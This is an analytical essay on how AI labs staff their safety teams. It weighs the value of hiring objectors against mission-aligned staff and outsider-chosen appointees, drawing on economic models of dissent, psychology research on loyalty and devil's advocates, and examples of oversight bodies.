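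The invented example is consistent with this. Suppose 40% of the 100 most determined objectors apply, but only 4% of the other 500 do. There are still 60 applicants, but 40 of them, or two-thirds, come from the most determined sixth of the objectors.

However, the employer in Prendergast's model cannot see what applicants want and picks among them at random, whereas labs can learn more about candidates from referees and fellowships. Determined opponents with a public record are the easiest to spot, and most of the mild doubters who might have passed unnoticed have not applied. If labs do select on belief, self-selection and screening together could remove almost everyone with doubts. The most likely exception is an opponent who keeps quiet about their views, but they would have to reveal those views to act on them.

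Prendergast also found that employers should sometimes want officials who are hostile to their clients. Clients complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly approved, so mistakes in their favour are more likely to go uncorrected. Where those mistakes are the main problem, a hostile official works harder to get cases right. A lab's product team is in a similar position to the client, because it will contest a mistaken decision to block its model but has much less reason to report a mistaken approval. A lab that wanted accurate advice would therefore have a selfish reason to keep some sceptics on its safety staff.

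The comparison is limited because the employer in the model can see whatever evidence the official finds. Hostility therefore affects how hard the official works but cannot distort the recommendation. The model doesn't cover an objector who exaggerates a test result to stop a launch, and managers who worry about that have a legitimate reason to be wary of objectors.

### The advice to refuse lab jobs

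Some people try to persuade worried researchers not to take safety jobs at AI companies. Remmelt Ellen does this in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post about jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks safety researchers cannot catch up while other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argues that methods for inspecting and steering models help companies sell them, and that a researcher who studies a dangerous capability may give someone the idea of building it. In his view, competition makes matters worse because managers can move safety staff to work they never agreed to do.

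Ellen's remaining reason is that a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and market its products. If he is right, skill and sincerity are no defence, since a respected researcher improves the company's image more than a mediocre one would.

Others go further and tell promising engineers never to take any job at a frontier lab. They reject the usual justifications, arguing that someone who joins to blow the whistle must be senior enough to see the important information, can probably do it only once, and may wait too long for proof that would convince outsiders. Someone who hopes to steer the company must rise within it without adopting its outlook, then push against its commercial interests. And anyone good enough for a lab to hire doesn't need to go there to learn the trade, because they could already do research at an independent evaluator or a policy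 organisation.

This advice is a problem for anyone who also wants more dissent inside the labs, because objectors are the people most likely to follow it. If it halved their application rate in the invented example, from 10% to 5%, only 30 would apply and three would join. On average, one or two of them would remain beside the 32 others, and objectors' share would fall from 9% to about 4.5%.

Ellen accepts part of this drawback. When someone asked whether it would be worse if other people filled the jobs, he answered that he would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join. He had collective action in mind, arguing that if career advisers such as 80,000 Hours stopped recommending the labs and explained why, a whole community would see that it might need to start restricting the labs' work. 80,000 Hours disagreed, replying that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best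 next step for some of its readers.

A commenter on Ellen's post argued the opposite. If a worried researcher turns down the job, someone less skilled and less motivated by safety will probably take it, and the company will get nearly the same publicity. The lab will also lose someone who could persuade colleagues, which matters because people who work together tend to converge in their beliefs. The commenter even favoured taking jobs that make models more capable, because colleagues will find an engineer's alarm harder to dismiss than a safety specialist's.

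Which side is right depends largely on how replaceable the person is and how many others refuse. One newcomer's refusal probably changes little, given how many people compete for each MATS fellowship. Mass refusal by experienced researchers could hurt a lab, because far fewer people could replace them. But managers would also be most likely to hear these researchers' objections, so the boycott most likely to work would also remove the most internal dissent.

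### How responsible people can make up an irresponsible company

Even if worried people do join, a company may still take a risk that none of its employees would choose. In purely financial terms, bankruptcy is about as bad for a company as the end of the world, because its shares are worth nothing either way. A company that considered only its finances might therefore risk a catastrophe to avoid bankruptcy. Almost any employee with sole control of the decision would refuse, but employees rarely have that control.

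Suppose all 35 people who remain in the invented example privately want to delay a launch. Each knows that if they alone refused to approve the model, the manager would ask a colleague to approve it, the launch would go ahead a few days late, and they would lose influence or perhaps their job. So each of them approves it. Ten people refusing together might stop the launch, but none of them knows who else would join in. A company can make this outcome more likely by recruiting people who think the risk is small, or by letting few employees see the worrying results. It may do both for ordinary reasons, such as cultural fit and security, without anyone intending to silence staff.

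This argument explains how an irresponsible decision could happen, but not how often it does. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is only partial evidence against the bleakest version of the argument, since releasing a model with those faults could also have been bad for business.

The argument also implies a limit to what better recruitment could achieve. If 35 people who all want a delay cannot bring one about, three more objectors would not help much unless the staff could find out what their colleagues thought and act together.

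### Catching a dangerous model without objectors

The most practical reply to this view is that a safety team does not need anyone who thinks the lab should stop building frontier AI. An accountant can refuse to sign false accounts without opposing the company's business. A tester needs skill, time and access to a model to discover that it would help someone make a biological weapon. The tester can then recommend a delay simply because they believe the model fails the lab's own standard. Kolter's committee has asked for delays, although he is not a known objector.

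Non-objectors also outnumber objectors, so a team may do well without objectors even if each remaining member is less likely to speak up. If each of the 32 people in the invented team has an independent 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw and raising it, at least one will do so about 97% of the time. With three objectors who each have an independent 50% chance, that figure would be 87.5%.

The 97% figure assumes that the 32 people would notice the flaw independently, and shared beliefs undermine that assumption. If all 32 trust the same safeguard for the same reason, they will tend to miss the flaw together, and the chance that anyone raises it falls towards 10%. Three people who distrust that safeguard could then be more useful than the other 32. But objectors can share blind spots too. And a manager learns nothing about a particular model from someone who would oppose every release, so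 objectors are useful here only if they find specific faults.

The reply is therefore most convincing for dangers that a lab already knows about and covers with required tests and agreed limits. It is less convincing when someone has to decide whether a result deserves more attention. If a model behaves strangely in two runs out of a hundred, the rules may not require anyone to look further, and whether the team spends another week on it may depend on how much its members already doubted the model.

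## The view that mission-aligned staff are the best dissenters

Many people in AI safety think that staff who joined a lab because they feared what its models could do make the best dissenters. Safety was their reason for taking the job, so they notice when the company neglects it, and they may be the most willing to spend another week investigating strange results. They know the systems well enough to find specific faults, and colleagues cannot easily dismiss them as people who want the company to fail. If this view is right, a lab may get better criticism by hiring people who share its purpose than by hiring its opponents.

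### The advice to join

The best-known version of the case is *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours substantially updated in August 2024. It suggests that some safety roles are among the most valuable jobs anywhere for people who fit them. A researcher inside a lab may have access to stronger models, more computing power and more information than one outside, and someone who drafts the lab's safety rules can talk to the people who will have to follow them.

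80,000 Hours adds that employees can become part of a company's "conscience", especially at a smaller one. They can organise complaints, blow the whistle or resign, and ordinary conversations with colleagues may shift the culture. It recommends spending almost all working time on doing the job well, because people usually take criticism more seriously from a high performer. Someone who argues badly for caution can do damage by making colleagues think the arguments are weak.

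But 80,000 Hours, a prominent source of advice on lab jobs, expects little from internal dissent and treats it as a bonus on top of the research. It warns that objecting will often change nothing and may backfire, and that a wish to influence the company probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

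Rob Wiblin, who hosts podcast episodes for 80,000 Hours, is more hopeful. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he urges lab employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He thinks this pressure works partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will conclude they are working for the villains. That would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. Objectors who never joined have less of this power because the lab has no goodwill from them to lose.

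80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites OpenAI employees as an example of success because their concerns about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. It does not list the commitments, so readers cannot judge how much OpenAI gave up.

A researcher who was about to join a lab's safety team weighed the same question in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*. An outsider's idea improves a model only if the people building that model read about it, like it and change their plans. At a lab, a manager has the job of persuading them. But the researcher thinks newcomers overestimate their influence and will find it much easier to change their team's views than the company's.

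### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained why someone very worried about AI might take a job at a lab. He had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and left in late 2025 to help Anthropic specify how its Claude models should behave. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important role in that. He still expects Anthropic to do more good than harm, because he thinks a leading lab is unusually well placed to share evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support regulation. Even if he changed his mind about the company, he might still work there if his own work did enough good.

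Carlsmith describes some precautions that would make dissent easier. He needs Anthropic's approval only for public writing about his work there, and can write freely about other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his Anthropic shares lose value. He also published his main views on AI before he joined, so readers can check whether they change.

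A reader on another forum, replying to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why Carlsmith would take the shares at all, arguing that someone in such a role should not stand to lose a fortune by judging a model unsafe. Carlsmith had accepted that the risk of distorted incentives would remain. He also admitted that Anthropic already employs so much of the field's talent that groupthink is a real concern, and that he was making this worse.

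Carlsmith is also wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would badly hurt its business. A safety adviser who recommends delaying a profitable model is relying on the company in this way.

### What happens to a team when worried people leave

People who think worried staff make labs safer have reason to fear that those staff will leave. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Joe Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who feel that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems.

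Departures can make a team less worried on average even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the ten members of a team rate the danger of a launch from 1 to 10, each giving a different number, and anyone more than three points above the average resigns. The average is 5.5, so the people at 9 and 10 leave. That lowers the average to 4.5, and now the person at 8 leaves too, although they would have stayed if the others had. The average ends up at 4, and a manager who asks for the team's opinion will get a calmer answer than before the resignations.

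Some observers thought this was happening at OpenAI in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* listed eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired, and described signs of a hollowed-out safety culture. But a list of departures is weak evidence about the views of the people who stayed or those OpenAI hired next.

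OpenAI still had outspoken safety staff two years after the departures of 2024. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects posts from 2026 in which one employee put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% and another wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. But both were among the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn.

### Why sharing a mission raises effort

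Economists have a theory of why employers benefit from staff who share their purpose. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak model an employee whose project either succeeds or fails. The employee's effort, *e*, equals the chance of success and reduces their payoff by *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays a bonus *b* for it. The employee also values success itself at θ, which is higher when the two share a mission.

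The employee does best by setting *e* = *b* + θ. The employer anticipates this and picks the bonus that maximises (*b* + θ)(π − *b*). If the employee has no better offer elsewhere and θ is smaller than π, the results are:

- bonus: *b* = (π − θ)/2
- effort: *e* = (π + θ)/2

Suppose π is 0.6. An employee with no interest in the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. An employee who cares somewhat (θ = 0.2) gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time, so the employer gets better work for a smaller bonus.

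This is a good argument for hiring testers who care about safety, because managers cannot easily check how hard a tester looked for faults. But the argument depends on what the lab counts as success. The best match for a lab that rewards accurate tests is someone who badly wants to know whether the model is dangerous, while the best match for one that rewards on-time launches is someone who badly wants the launch. Neither tester needs to approve of the lab. An objector who is desperate for the tests to be right could be more motivated to test well than a colleague who admires the company and finds testing dull.

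Besley and Ghatak, like Schneider, warned that matching can make an organisation resist change. That could be an advantage for a lab. Staff who joined because the company promised to be careful may fight hard against a plan to become less careful.

### Two measurements of mismatch

In *Motivating Agents* (2016), Jeffrey Carpenter and Erick Gong measured how much the mission affects workers' output. They surveyed potential participants about their political preferences, then weeks later randomly assigned them to prepare mailings for Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Random assignment separated the effect of the mission from other differences between workers, which is hard to do when people choose their own employers. Participants assigned to the candidate they preferred produced 72% more than those assigned to his opponent. Linking pay to output raised production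 a lot among the mismatched participants but only modestly among the others.

The 72% figure probably overstates what a lab would lose by hiring objectors as testers. A Romney supporter had a reason to prepare Obama's mailings slowly, since each one helped the candidate they opposed. An objector who tests a model has a reason to work thoroughly, since a thorough test may turn up grounds to delay its release. The comparison fits people who build safeguards better, since an objector might put little effort into a safeguard if finishing it would allow the release to go ahead.

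*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), a study of permanent jobs by Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, found a smaller effect. It combined US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to follow procurement officers, who oversee government contracts, through changes of president. When an officer did not share the president's party, cost overruns on their contracts were higher by about 8% of the average overrun.

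The economists compared the same officers under different presidents, so lasting differences in ability between Democrats and Republicans cannot explain the gap. They think lower morale is the most likely reason.

These officers became mismatched because their leaders changed, and lab employees can become mismatched when their company's policies change. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Someone who had joined because of that pledge might no longer have agreed with the company's approach. The procurement study suggests that this person's work could suffer. But the study measured overruns, not whether mismatched officers challenged more bad decisions. If they did, a lab might find an 8% cost acceptable.

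### When loyal members speak up

A devoted employee could work hard without dissenting, staying late every night to finish a plan they should have challenged. In a 2008 paper, the psychologist Dominic Packer introduced the normative conflict model to explain when group members dissent. He argued that people who identify strongly with a group, meaning they see membership as an important part of who they are, follow its norms only as long as they think the norms are good for the group. Psychologists had generally expected such people to conform. Packer argued that if they decide a norm is harming the group, they will accept the discomfort of saying so because they care about its future. Members with weaker ties have less reason to take that risk, so they tend to keep quiet or drift away.

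In *Loyal Deviance* (2010), Packer and Alison Chasteen tested the model on members of existing social groups. They measured how strongly people identified with their group, and asked some to consider how one of its norms might harm the group and others to consider how it might harm individuals. Strongly identified members were more willing to express disagreement after thinking about harm to the group. Weakly identified members did not respond in the same way.

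This supports a central part of the case for mission-aligned staff, since it found loyalty and dissent in the same people. It also suggests that, at a lab, saying "this launch could destroy the company's reputation" may do more to persuade loyal colleagues to speak up than saying "this launch makes me uncomfortable".

However, the researchers prompted people to think about the harm, whereas lab employees have to notice it themselves, often while colleagues insist that there isn't any. Participants also risked much less than an employee who contradicts the chief executive a week before a launch. The experiments show that loyal people can be willing to dissent, but not how often loyal employees would do so with their careers at stake.

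### When loyal employees hide problems

The strongest contrary evidence comes from research on employees who behave unethically to help their employer. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell surveyed employees in two studies, asking how far they agreed with statements that they would help their organisation by, for example, exaggerating the quality of its products or withholding negative information from customers. They also measured how strongly the employees identified with the organisation and how firmly they believed in returning favours.

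Employees who identified strongly with their organisation were more willing to do such things if they also believed strongly in returning favours. This combination is easy to imagine at a lab. A young researcher whose employer has given them a famous mentor, a large salary and shares that may soon be worth millions could feel that they owe the company something. They may return the favour by describing an awkward test result a little more gently in the published report.

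The finding depended on the belief about favours, so it does not show that loyalty generally makes people dishonest. The surveys also recorded only what people said they would do, and someone willing to exaggerate a product's quality might be horrified by the far more serious act of hiding a catastrophic risk. But safety staff make many small decisions about wording and emphasis, which are closer to what Umphress and her colleagues asked about.

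### What might tip loyalty one way or the other

Packer and Chasteen asked about harm to the group itself, while the statements in the surveys described ways to help an organisation at other people's expense. Both findings could hold for the same employee. Suppose a tester finds that a model sometimes deletes users' files. Customers will notice within days and blame the company, so a loyal tester has good reason to report the problem. Now suppose the model occasionally gives slightly too much help to someone planning a cyberattack, and nobody is likely to trace an attack back to it. Delaying the release would hurt the company, while most of the harm from going ahead would fall on strangers, so loyalty to the company favours keeping quiet.

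It would help if the tester were loyal to reducing danger rather than to the employer. Umphress and her colleagues measured attachment to the organisation, and someone attached mainly to the purpose might see a softened test report as a betrayal. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company, so that they don't talk only to people whose incomes depend on its success. Carlsmith said in advance that he would not feel obliged to defend Anthropic's conduct. A recruiter who looks only for enthusiasm about "the mission" could easily miss the difference between loyalty to the purpose and loyalty to the company.

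The consequences of speaking up matter too. The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 alleged that it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denied this and said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information. Mowshowitz quotes a comment that the three had pushed the company to improve and defended it against criticism they considered unfair. If so, they were close to the loyal dissenters in Packer's model. The researchers warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, as long as enough of those colleagues doubt it.

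Researchers could test some of these conditions on lab employees. They would first measure each participant's loyalty to the company and, separately, their concern about AI risk. They would then give each participant a fictional test report, randomly varying whether the flaw it described would hurt the company or only outsiders, and ask whether the participant would recommend a delay. If employees with high company loyalty recommended a delay much more often when the flaw would hurt the company than when it would hurt only outsiders, a lab would know that it needed other people to look out for harm to outsiders.

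### Questioning how a model is built, but not whether to build it

Even staff who challenge every flawed launch may never ask their lab to stop building more capable models. Jacob Coxon, who helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, wrote on X that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe they have to build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. Someone who accepts this can treat almost any new danger as a reason for their own lab to keep competing and take more care.

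A high estimate of the danger does not necessarily change the conclusion. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best, though it did not yet have a plan to ensure that an AI system more capable than people would obey its creators.

Carlsmith comes closer to questioning the whole enterprise. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with today's knowledge of safety. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may do it anyway, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own. But he doesn't believe Anthropic should shut down now, so he is not an objector, though he agrees with objectors about much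 of the danger.

Many lab employees seem comfortable asking for restraint that would apply to everyone. In July 2026 more than 1,000 people in the technology industry called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later fired, counted 1,386 signatures and guessed they represented 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too, so his staff could sign without defying him. Asking Amodei to cancel Anthropic's next model while its rivals carried on would have been much harder, and an employee who thinks the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier would see no reason to ask.

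## The view that outsiders should choose

A lab that wants staff who will ask that question could let outsiders help choose them. An independent hiring panel is a group outside management's control that assesses applicants and makes or limits the choice. External nomination means an outside body proposes the candidates, whoever makes the final choice. Supporters of these arrangements need not believe that managers hire dishonestly. If Van den Steen is right, a manager who trusts a safeguard will sincerely judge the candidates who also trust it to be the best.

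Economists have worked out when a boss benefits from someone who disagrees. Their models support having some disagreement on a safety team, but they don't show as clearly that outsiders have to supply it.

### How a reluctant subordinate changes the boss's choice

Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2009), in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, modelled an organisation of two people. A decision maker with access to the evidence picks a project, and an implementer, who may not have seen the evidence, carries it out. Each has a favourite project. They use "dissent" to mean only that these favourites differ, so an implementer can dissent without voicing any disagreement.

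The subordinate who carries out a project influences the boss's decision through effort. People work harder on a project if they like it or expect it to succeed. If the subordinate shares the boss's preference for a project, the boss can pick it despite bad evidence and still get decent work. If the subordinate dislikes that project, only good evidence will make them work hard on it, and the boss has to take this into account.

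The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a boss must choose between project A, the boss's favourite, and project B. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and the wrong one can't succeed. A test identifies the right project 65% of the time. The chance that the subordinate does the work well equals the chance that the project is right, or half that if they dislike the project. The boss values success with A twice as much as success with B.

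Now suppose the test favours B. If the subordinate also prefers A, then A would succeed 12% of the time (35% × 35%) and B 21% of the time (65% × 32.5%). The boss values a success with A twice as much as one with B, and so still picks A despite the test. If the subordinate prefers B, then A would succeed only 6% of the time and B 42%, so the boss picks B despite preferring A.

The reluctance has a cost when the test favours A. Both kinds of subordinate then end up working on A, but the one who dislikes it succeeds half as often. Whether disagreement pays overall depends on how good the test is:

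| Accuracy of the test | Success rate, subordinate prefers A | Success rate, subordinate prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | 23% |
| 65% | 27% | 32% |
| 80% | 48% | 48% |

At 55%, the test is so weak that the gain from following it is smaller than the loss from reduced effort. At 80%, the evidence is strong enough that the boss would follow it anyway, so a reluctant subordinate adds nothing, and would do harm if A were usually the right project. Disagreement helps between these two levels, where the evidence is worth following but the boss is tempted to ignore it.

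According to Landier and colleagues, disagreement also makes the boss's choices more credible. An implementer who hasn't seen the test results learns nothing from the choice of A if everyone knows the boss will pick it whatever the test shows, but has a reason to expect success if the boss would pick A only on good evidence.

At a lab, the implementer most resembles an engineer who builds safeguards for a launch. An engineer who thinks it is premature will work half-heartedly unless the managers can show evidence that the launch is safe. A tester who finds faults, or an adviser who recommends a delay, affects the decision more directly than this engineer does.

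### A risk manager who can refuse

A bank's risk manager is a better comparison for advisers who can block a release. After the 2008 financial crisis, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in *Financial Risk Management*, modelled a trader who selects one of two assets and a risk manager who approves or refuses the purchase. The trader prefers the riskier asset because it pays more if it succeeds and the trader does not bear the losses. A risk manager who is paid differently can correct this, because the trader knows that the manager will probably refuse a purchase that goes against the evidence.

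Let α be the chance that the public evidence points to the right asset. The trader earns *g*₁ if the risky asset succeeds and *g*₂ if the safer one does, and the risk manager earns *h*₁ or *h*₂. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of approval rises in proportion to what the risk manager expects to earn. When the evidence favours the safer asset, the trader follows it if:

α²*h*₂*g*₂ > (1 − α)²*h*₁*g*₁

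If the evidence is right 70% of the time (α = 0.7), α² is about 5.4 times (1 − α)². A risk manager who earns the same from either asset therefore keeps the trader honest unless the trader earns more than 5.4 times as much from the risky asset as from the safer one. If the risk manager instead earns three times as much from the risky asset, that limit falls to 1.8 times.

This condition does not depend on who hired the risk manager. OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness job with equity on top of the salary. If a successful launch would make that equity much more valuable, even someone an outside panel chose for their independence would still have a financial reason to approve the launch.

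In the model, the trader can also offer the risk manager favours, such as a well-paid job on the trading side, in return for lax supervision. These favours can make an otherwise effective risk manager useless, and the danger grows the more the trader's potential reward exceeds the risk manager's. A research director at a lab could similarly offer a safety adviser a more prestigious post.

Landier and colleagues found that a bank can make its risk manager readier to refuse purchases that go against the evidence, without hiring anyone different, by charging more for the capital behind them. A large enough charge always works in the model, but in practice it does little if the information is poor or the bank sets the charge too low. A lab could do something similar by requiring much more testing once a model crosses a warning threshold.

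### An adviser who expects to change the boss's mind

Disagreement may also affect how hard someone looks for evidence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies a decision maker who relies on an adviser to investigate. The two want the same outcome but expect the investigation to show different things. The adviser decides how much effort to put in, and can withhold the findings but not falsify them.

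Suppose the question is how many weeks to delay a launch. The manager's best guess is zero and the adviser's is μ, and both lose the square of any error. Let ρ be the weight that a test result deserves compared with prior opinion. If the manager will see whatever the adviser finds, the adviser's gain from getting a result is:

(reduction in uncertainty) + (2ρ − ρ²)μ²

If prior opinion and the test are equally reliable, each with a variance of 1, then ρ is ½ and the reduction in uncertainty is ½. An adviser who agrees with the manager gains 0.5 from a result. An adviser who expects to need one week more than the manager does gains 1.25, because they also expect the result to move the manager toward their view, so the second adviser will put more work into the test.

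However, this adviser may keep quiet about a result that suggests no delay. The manager knows this, so when the adviser reports nothing, the manager becomes suspicious and leans further against the adviser's view. That suspicion gives the adviser a second reason to work, since only hard evidence will dispel it. Che and Kartik show that the best adviser disagrees with the manager at least a little, because the extra effort that a slight disagreement produces more than makes up for the little that the adviser withholds.

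The disagreement has to be about the facts. An adviser who expects the same test results as the manager but wants more caution has no reason to think a test will change the manager's mind. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, a small difference of this kind makes the manager worse off, though a large one can help. Someone who opposes every release on principle but agrees with the manager about the dangers may therefore be a less useful tester than someone who thinks the manager is wrong about this particular model.

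In the model, another kind of adviser works harder and hides nothing. This adviser expects the tests to reveal more danger than the manager does but, for any given result, is somewhat keener to launch. With the numbers above, an adviser who expects to need one week more, but prefers a delay half a week shorter once the facts are in, gains 0.75 from a result, compared with 0.5 for the like-minded adviser. After seeing the result, this adviser and the manager want the same delay. Worried researchers who believe in their company roughly fit this description, so the model somewhat supports the case for mission-aligned staff.

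Evans and Reiche (2022), in *When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, add that an adviser who leans the same way as the decision maker is better if precise information is easy to get and the truth probably lies near the middle of the range. A contrarian is better if the truth probably lies near one of two extremes, or if only coarse information is available. Coarse information may be common in safety testing, where a result often shows that a model passed or failed but not by how much.

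These results complicate the case for having outsiders do the hiring, because in Che and Kartik's model the decision maker benefits from choosing an adviser who disagrees. Outsiders are needed only if managers fail to see that benefit or care about something other than the right decision, such as launching before a rival. It is plausible that managers fail to see the benefit, because a manager who is sure of a safeguard will expect to gain little from someone who keeps testing it.

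The model is also an argument against giving an outside appointee the final decision, because an adviser with that power no longer has to persuade anyone and so puts less effort into finding evidence. But Che and Kartik compared only full control with no control, and a right to refuse a release, like the risk manager's, falls between the two.

### Why an assigned critic does less than a real one

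A lab might hope to get these benefits more easily by asking a loyal employee to argue against each launch. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth spent years testing this idea, and described her experiments in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). In the first, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award for an injury. All the participants favoured a low award. The experimenters controlled the messages, and in some groups one supposed member argued for a high award, making the same arguments either as a sincere opinion or because an experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate.

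Participants who had faced a sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for their original view.

To test whether it matters if a devil's advocate believes the argument, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument and one known to believe it. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested solutions. Participants who had heard the sincere dissenter suggested more and better solutions than those in any other group. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed the argument.

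Nemeth thinks people engage less with someone who is playing a part, because they cannot change that person's mind. Her second study measured how many good ideas people had, not whether they made the right decision. A brief discussion among strangers is also very different from a release meeting.

In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had more success with an assigned critic. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. They persisted less with a losing choice when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned critic may be useful where real disagreement already exists, perhaps because the role gives people permission to voice it.

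Outside appointments carry a similar risk. If a lab announced that a panel had chosen someone to fill "the critic's seat", colleagues might treat even sincere objections as part of the job. Outsiders who want their appointee to change minds would do better to choose someone for an ordinary safety post.

### Four ways of involving outsiders

Outsiders can enter the process at different points, and each point leaves management with different powers.

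With a hiring panel, the lab advertises a post and candidates apply. The panel interviews them, checks their work and picks one. Management might keep a narrow right to refuse the panel's choice, for instance if the candidate fails a security check. Once hired, the person is an ordinary employee whom managers can reassign or dismiss unless the rules forbid it.

With an outside shortlist, an independent body searches for candidates and sends the company several names, and the company must pick one. Missouri fills its higher courts this way. A commission gives the governor three names and makes the choice itself if the governor takes too long. Without such a deadline, a lab that disliked the list could leave the post empty. OpenAI went months without a permanent head of preparedness. The company will also probably choose the candidate it expects to cause the least trouble, so the body must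 list only people it would be content to see hired.

US corporate monitors reverse these roles. When a company settles a criminal case, the Department of Justice sometimes requires it to accept a monitor, an outsider who checks whether it makes the reforms it promised. The company usually proposes three candidates and may say which it prefers. Prosecutors interview them, and senior officials approve one or ask for more names. The company pays the monitor but cannot dismiss them, and the settlement sets the length of the job. The weakness is that a company can propose three people with a reputation for being easy to work with, and candidates who want more of this work have a reason to earn that reputation.

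Britain's Senior Managers Regime leaves most of the choice with the employer. A bank selects its chief risk officer and then applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which decides, with a second regulator's consent, whether the person is fit for the post. The Authority can refuse or attach conditions, but it cannot choose someone else. This should keep out incompetent or dishonest people, but it would not usually affect which of two competent candidates the bank hires when one is more willing to say no. The regime may have more effect after the appointment, because the officer is personally accountable to the regulators and the bank needs its board's approval to remove its head of risk.

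| Design | Who nominates | Who chooses | Who approves | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring panel | Candidates apply | Panel | Management, on narrow grounds | Management, unless the rules forbid it |
| Outside shortlist | Independent body | Company | Nobody else | Management, unless the rules forbid it |
| Corporate monitor | Company | Department of Justice | Senior department officials | Department of Justice |
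| Senior Managers Regime | Bank | Bank | Regulators | Bank, with its board's approval; regulators can withdraw their approval |

For a head of preparedness, the outside shortlist has an advantage over the other arrangements because it brings in people who would not have applied and still lets the company judge whether it can work with them. The monitor's protection from dismissal would be harder to copy because it depends on a prosecutor who can punish the company for breaking the settlement.

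### What proposals for AI companies specify

Several groups have proposed new oversight bodies for labs, but they have been more precise about what these bodies would examine than about who would appoint their members. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose auditors who report directly to the board. A chief audit executive inside the company would draw up an audit plan for the board to approve, and outside specialists could do part of the work. The proposal is organised around four design questions: what to audit, whether to use employees or contractors, how often to audit, and what auditors may see. The four do not include who should appoint the chief audit executive, though the internal audit profession's standards expect the board to approve the appointment and any removal.

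*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that labs create a board and a team to oversee how they use their most advanced systems internally. Its main recommendation has these bodies supervise decisions and enforce the lab's safety rules, but does not specify whether the lab's managers would pick the members. If they did, the new board could turn out much like OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group.

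Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, are more concerned with how a company picks its auditors. They want standard terms that stop labs from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between a lab and an auditor in either direction. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. These rules are for outside firms, but the waiting period would suit safety staff too. An adviser who could not take a job in product development for two years after leaving would have less to gain from pleasing the people who build the product.

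### The invented example with different hiring

The earlier example started with 1,000 qualified people, of whom 600 were objectors, and ended with objectors making up 9% of the staff who remained. Outsiders could change that result at more than one stage. The table adds one change at a time:

| Change | Objectors who remain | Others who remain | Objectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 32 | 9% |
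| A panel makes offers to 20% of applicants in both groups | 6 | 32 | 16% |
| Nominators also raise objectors' application rate from 10% to 30% | 18 | 32 | 36% |
| Objectors also stay as often as others (80%) | 29 | 32 | 47% |

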